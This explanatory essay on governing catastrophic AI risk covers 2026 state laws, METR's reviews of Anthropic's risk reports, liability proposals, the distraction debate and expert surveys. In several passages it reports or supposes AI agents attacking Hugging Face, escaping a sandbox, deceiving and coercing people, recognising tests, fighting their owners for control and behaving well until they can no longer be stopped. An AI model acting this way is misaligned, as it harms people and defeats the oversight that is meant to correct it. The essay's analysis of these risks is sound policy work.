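Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
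| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers, and a company with revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. A fine this small can't deter a company that expects to gain much more by breaking the rules.

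The fine, though, is only for breaking rules about safety frameworks and reports. A company that caused a disaster would also face lawsuits and angry customers. Publishing the frameworks can help victims sue, because a company that skips a precaution it promised has given them good evidence. Whistleblower protection helps with detection, the first condition for deterrence.

The duties in the table mostly require developers to provide information, which can arrive too late. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a developer that met even New York's 72-hour deadline might have reported it after it was over. That deadline is short enough for dangers that develop more slowly.

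Congress could also replace the state laws with weaker ones. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which had leaked by October 2026, would have overridden a lot of state law. It was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. A company may know the subject better than legislators do, so its advice can be useful, but it also has an interest in how strict the rules are.

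### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Courts and regulators can act on a hidden danger only if somebody can find it. The fullest public attempt so far to look for such dangers is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is unlikely, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and because severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

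METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

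Sceptics can fairly cite this review, because independent experts who had read the company's internal report agreed that the present danger was low. The review gives much less support to the argument about accountability. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model will be less safe unless the safeguards improve too.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond people's ability to manage it. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

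Outside review can change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to publish a corrected version. But these reviews depended on the company's cooperation. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

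METR's access has since improved. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such an arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

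Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. The last point matters most, because a bank supervisor acts for a government that can fine or close the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check, since METR's criticism in May led to a promised correction. From 2028 the Illinois law will require outside audits, so developers will no longer be able to opt out. That is more than a year away, and AI models improved a great deal in less time than that in 2026.

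### If institutions need people less

Everything so far assumes that courts and governments will keep working for people. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that refuses to shoot.

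If AI could do nearly all the work, institutions would lose much of this reason to listen. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's wages and spending would quickly run short of money in a general strike. If AI companies paid that 80% instead, the government would have more to fear from a company threatening to leave than from a strike. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Each company would replace workers to save money, each ministry would automate because its neighbours had, and people with less economic power would find it harder to get political help to reverse the trend.

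Legal institutions could change in the same way. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will be subject to the law in practice, use contracts and courts for their own purposes, and help make and enforce the law. Regulators might then rely on AI to judge whether AI is safe. This has already begun on a small scale. METR's investigators had to use an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts of the July attack.

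One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that a government can serve people without depending on their taxes. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and gas and is still a healthy democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI does most of the work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need people for this work.

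People could also keep their influence by owning the machines. Hanson suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. This would protect people's incomes if courts still enforced the policies. AI could also help ordinary citizens by giving them good legal advice or checking what officials do. And AI has hardly begun to replace workers, since Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on American jobs up to mid-2026.

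Hanson accepts that AIs might slowly gain wealth until humans were no longer at the centre of civilisation. He notes that many critics consider this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position under the same rules people follow now. Part of the disagreement is therefore about values. A person who would be content with a comfortable income in a world run by machines may not consider this outcome a catastrophe. In the basic case, however, a lasting loss of human control is a catastrophe, and courts could help bring it about even by enforcing every contract fairly.

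Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody knows how strong it is. It would probably take years, and some of its effects would show up in ordinary statistics, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. That would give people more warning than a sudden takeover would. But it could weaken accountability just as AI becomes powerful enough for accountability to matter most.

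### Charging for near misses

Some of these problems have partial solutions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that a company can't pay for a catastrophe, and proposes making it pay for near misses instead. In his example, an AI that runs a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug then makes 100 of them ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm, and ordinary damages come to $10 million. But suppose the court also finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

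0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so Weil would have the court award each victim another $20 million. The company would then pay for the risk it took with everyone else's lives while it still had the money.

American courts would resist this. They usually award such punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. Weil's would be 200 times larger. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Estimating the 0.2% would also be very hard. Weil replies that any safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

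Hanson suggests a formula that avoids estimating the probability. In *Foom Liability*, he would set the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum, *F* is a number greater than 1, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property, and that its owners monitored it negligently. With *H* at $10 million, *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, a harm with none of the signs would cost the company $11 million, and one with five of them would cost $352 million. A court might find about five in the attack on Hugging Face, if it agreed with California that OpenAI had been careless.

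Hanson is less worried about AI than most people who want such rules. He offers this one as a compromise that would be a small burden if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large. Yudkowsky said he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Both Hanson and Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. In Weil's version, models with more dangerous capabilities would need more cover, so a developer could release a model only after persuading an insurer or its own investors that it was safe enough. An insurer could then object to a release before it caused harm, much as Frances Kelsey did.

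Weil admits that his scheme works badly if small failures rarely come before large ones. A company might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the chance of a large one. A model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would never produce a near miss for courts to punish. American courts have little power over developers in China, and they might have little over American ones if the government took over their work. Courts also can't hold a company liable if its only fault was to speed up a race that made its rivals careless.

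Liability is therefore a good way to prevent accidents like those on California's freeways, and it could make developers more careful about any danger that first gives warning on a small scale. To prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning and can't be undone, someone would need the power to refuse permission beforehand and a test good enough to show when to use it. AI regulators in most places have neither the power nor the test that Kelsey had, and the state laws of 2026 do more to help them find out about dangers than to let them refuse permission.

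## Arguments about hype, distraction and expert opinion

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

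Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

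Many critics responded to the warning by saying that the industry was promoting itself, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, or that serious experts don't believe it. These objections are about the people who gave the warning or about its effects, and they don't address any step of the basic case. They can still matter, because hardly any readers can check Hubinger's figure, so they have to decide how far to trust him.

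### Whether the people who build AI know best

The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story on the public. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepted that both Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. His complaint is that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. Journalists and politicians then assume, he argues, that the people who make AI must know best what it will do to the world.

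Ball gives several examples. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, a story that Ball says he could have made up himself. Ball also says nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10% figure. He writes that Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize impresses interviewers, but that his claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. Ball is equally sceptical about optimistic claims. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, another Nobel laureate, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and Ball says this forecast dismays drug developers just as much.

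He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on society. An engineer at Anthropic knows a lot about step 1 of the basic case, and about how models behave, which is part of step 2. Other questions are about politics and war, such as whether governments would stop a dangerous system in time and whether an AI could defeat an army. Hubinger's 10% estimate combines his judgement on all of these, and he may know no more about some of them than a well-read outsider.

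This is a good reason to trust the figure less, but not to replace it with a lower one. The people Ball cites include linguists and a professor of AI and society, who have no special knowledge of warfare either. If nobody is an expert on the whole question, everyone should be less sure of the answer, including people who are sure nothing will happen. Insiders also see things outsiders can't, such as the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

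Ball goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable. This is partly true, because people choose where to work. Anthropic has always presented itself as the safety-minded company, so it probably attracts people who were already worried. Ten worried Anthropic employees should therefore count for less than ten worried people picked at random from the field.

The claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to defend, because the companies didn't invent it. Irving John Good described a self-improving machine in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball himself mentions, came out in 2014, a year before Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. The companies may still have spread the idea and shaped how people talk about it.

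Ball also objects to newspapers saying that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and to METR's report describing agents as coordinators and recruiters with their own projects. He thinks such language hides the responsibility of OpenAI, whose lax security made the attack possible. He adds that the company's staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is fair criticism of OpenAI, but it gives little reassurance about the danger, because people can fail to stop an AI in time by not paying attention.

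### Motives on both sides

A cruder argument is that the warnings are marketing. President Trump's talk of a conspiracy is one version, and a more common one is that "our product could end the world" is a boast. Ball himself concedes that alarm can help sell the technology, since anything that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. The companies do have something to sell. Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to offer shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

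Alarm can also cost AI companies money. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would severely hurt a company about to sell shares. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan is also poor marketing, although a reputation for honesty can be valuable.

Coxon anticipated the charge. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that executives tone down their fears for the press. The denial by itself is worth little, because someone running a marketing stunt would write the same thing. His resignation is better evidence that he was sincere, because he gave up his job. (A sceptic could reasonably ask whether he kept any shares.)

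Even a completely sincere resignation is weak evidence of danger, because AI companies employ thousands of people and one of them might well resign in alarm even if there were nothing to fear. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of at least one such resignation is 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who had put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to about 14%. Coxon's reasons could raise that estimate further, but readers would have to examine them, and knowing his motives wouldn't help with that.

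People who play down the risk have interests as well. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said in 2023 that speculation about the future was in danger of crowding out AI's present problems. Meta was building large AI models and stood to lose from strict rules on them. Academics who study biased software compete for attention and grants with those who study extinction, and charities that work on AI safety raise money from people who fear a catastrophe. Disqualifying everyone with an interest in the answer would exclude almost everyone who discusses the subject.

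In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) sensibly proposes that decision-makers filter out attacks on the character and motives of people who warn of danger, unless the attacks bear on whether their advice is credible. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and said they helped technology firms. Price has an interest of his own, since he co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk.

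Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, the company's managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's irritation with the engineers was not evidence about whether the seals would hold. But Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a superintelligence.

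Price also says we should be more suspicious of experts who dismiss a catastrophic risk than of those who warn of one, because wrongly ignoring a risk would do much more harm than a false alarm. This is reasonable advice about what to investigate, but it doesn't make the warnings any more likely to be right.

The worried side also avoids arguments, by calling sceptics "denialists". Yampolskiy, for instance, has compared them to people who deny climate change. The word suits someone who rejects a well-established finding, such as that HIV causes AIDS. But nobody has established the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people who worry about one disagree enormously. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists estimates of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, over 80% from Dan Hendrycks and over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Amodei can differ from Yudkowsky by at least 70 points without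 being a denialist, a critic who says 1% isn't obviously one either. The label would be fair for someone who refused to accept that the July attack happened. Using it more widely suggests that sceptics' objections come from a character flaw, which gives the speaker an excuse not to answer them.

### The Distraction Argument

Critics who accept that Coxon meant well often say such warnings do harm anyway. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London (UCL), has said the warnings may conveniently hide the dangers AI already poses, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball's examples of existing dangers are fraud, child abuse images, theft of artists' work and fake political videos.

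Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the table below. Its second premise is that if the talk has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today. It follows that the talk is a distraction. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would make people neglect present harms.

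| Alleged effect | Main reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves | They were powerful already, and executives in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
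| AI companies steer public debate toward future risks | Google's chief executive called its image generator's biased pictures "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk |

The reply about investment is persuasive. The reply about companies is weak because one embarrassing product doesn't show what companies usually talk about. The reply about laws is out of date. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, so some politicians now legislate with advanced AI in mind, though that doesn't show that they neglected deepfakes as a result. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data may reduce present harms without reducing the risk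 of extinction, so someone with a fixed budget might have to choose between the two goals.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, or assumed it would become conscious, and few discussed the computers, companies and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such speculation harms efforts to regulate present-day AI. They note that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio later chaired a group drafting the Commission's code of practice for AI.

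Their criticism of the papers is useful, but a review of papers about extinction can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had written them. The political examples are also mixed. Bareis and colleagues say that ties between technology investors and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with the president's calling the danger a hoax later the same year.

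### An experiment with headlines

Part of the distraction claim is that ordinary people might care less about present harms after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recorded their hypotheses before each study, 69 in total.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

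The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three measures. "Capability" was how likely people thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants and measured capability. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons and measured likelihood and impact. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans and measured all three.

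The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, they rose by 0.31, but this could easily have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, which tests whether the headlines distracted people from those harms.

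| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
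| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call an effect real. Only one result meets that threshold, and it goes against the distraction claim, because people became slightly more concerned about present harms.

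The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 just misses the threshold and is what a critic would predict, but Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's figures imply that the true change in impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The results may differ by chance, because of the British participants, or because people rated one statement of each type in Study 2 but all of them in Study 3.

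In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But it only covers the minutes after reading five headlines, not years of news coverage. Participants could also rate themselves very concerned about every risk, without having to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

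### Money, searches and legislators' time

People can easily say in a survey that they care about a risk, but grants and working hours are limited. For evidence on these, Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, collected in 2023 after a spring of heavy news coverage about extinction. Grunewald sympathized more with the people worried about extinction.

Google search data showed little sign of distraction. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. The estimates depend on a simple model of what causes people to search, and Grunewald admitted that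 the model was not accurate.

Funding for work on present harms also held up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. This rules out a sudden collapse, but these groups may have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction, and foundations can take months to change their priorities.

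Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi measured how legislators and regulators spent their time. Grunewald found that members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But introducing a bill takes far less work than passing one, so Congress could introduce many bills on these problems and still seriously neglect them. Someone could test the claim better by counting the days of hearings and the staff that Congress gave to each kind of harm before and after Coxon's resignation. If the time spent on fraud and bias fell as the time spent on extinction rose, critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

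Some measures would help with both, which makes the competition less severe. A law requiring companies to report accidents can uncover a biased hiring program as well as an agent that has escaped its sandbox. For this reason, Price recommends that the two camps work together.

Even if the critics are entirely right and every hour spent on extinction comes out of the time for fraud and deepfakes, that would be a reason to divide the time differently, not evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. Drivers can fairly complain if a council uses a meeting about potholes to prepare for a hurricane, but their complaint has no bearing on whether the hurricane will arrive. To decide how much time extinction deserves, people need an estimate of how likely it is, which the Distraction Argument doesn't provide.

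### Surveys of experts

Some serious experts believe in catastrophic AI risk, although people sometimes say that none do. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

A more reasonable version of the argument is that such views are rare among researchers. The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. Its 2023 survey received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those contacted. One question asked for the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5%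 and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this question. The mean is higher because some people gave very high figures.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the question was framed and who chose to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had misunderstood the method and so underrated it, partly because her team had described an earlier survey too briefly.

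Self-selection can distort such results. When people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar question beforehand, their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers'. But even with a response rate of 15%, the 2023 survey contradicts the claim that no serious expert is worried. Suppose that everyone who ignored it would have answered 0%. The mean for all the researchers contacted would then be about 0.15 × 16.2%, or 2.4%, and about 660 people who publish at leading conferences would still have answered 5% or more. That is too many specialists for the view to be fringe, even if most of their colleagues reject it.

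Asking a different question gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in what they believe is the largest such survey. One open question was "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, a member of the team, reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for Responsible AI UK, that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. A further 4.0% mentioned keeping AI under human control.

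Karanam answers the question in the title with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not", but the data don't support so strong an answer. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still name misinformation as the bigger worry because it is already happening, just as drivers who worry most about traffic or the cost of petrol still wear seat belts. Some of the answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophic misuse, which is part of the basic case. The survey does show that extinction isn't what most researchers think of first, and critics can fairly quote it against newspapers that suggest otherwise.

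| Survey | People | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Over 4,000 AI researchers | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 169 experts and forecasters | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Group medians from 0.38% to 4.75% |
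| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts and forecasters | Probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Medians of 62% and 70% |

In the 2022 forecasting exercise, superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave the lowest median, and specialists in existential risk gave the highest. On the much less drastic question in 2026, superforecasters gave a higher median than the experts, 70% compared with 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both groups answered in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A single plane crash could kill 50 people, so these forecasts are almost no evidence about extinction, but they do show that cautious forecasters don't regard AI as harmless.

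AI Impacts' newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. People can want that because they worry about jobs or fraud, so this result isn't an estimate of catastrophic risk either.

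### What an expert's percentage is worth

Shendruk, a data journalist, calls the probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of a plane crash on a century of flights, but nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI. She argues that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge that makes their guesses better than anyone else's.

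The 2023 survey gives her plenty of support. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The survey's paper reports signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". Superforecasters have also made large mistakes about AI. In 2022 they gave it about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in time.

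But a rough estimate can be better than none. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers said about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to show which figure was right. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were far closer. They had tested the parts, so they had much more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. An estimate of AI risk therefore deserves less trust than theirs, and "about 5%" should mean something like "I can't rule this out and wouldn't bet on it".

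Shendruk's argument also applies to low numbers. If a 10% estimate has no basis because nobody has any data, an estimate of 0.1% has no basis for the same reason, and a dismissal needs a figure at least that low. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the experts who say 0.1% have the better judgement, and a 10% chance that those who say 10% do. The reader's own estimate should be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

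Even a reader who strongly favours the sceptical experts can't dismiss the risk on their authority. That would require being almost certain that the worried experts are wrong, and a poll can't provide that certainty.

In a smaller study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to learn why they disagree. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

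People who worry about AI often conclude that sceptics haven't read the arguments, which may be true of some. Scepticism could also come first, because someone who finds the whole subject implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's survey covered only 111 people and included no experiment, so it can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out more by teaching the arguments, along with the best objections to them, to a random half of a group of unworried experts and seeing whether that half changed its estimates.
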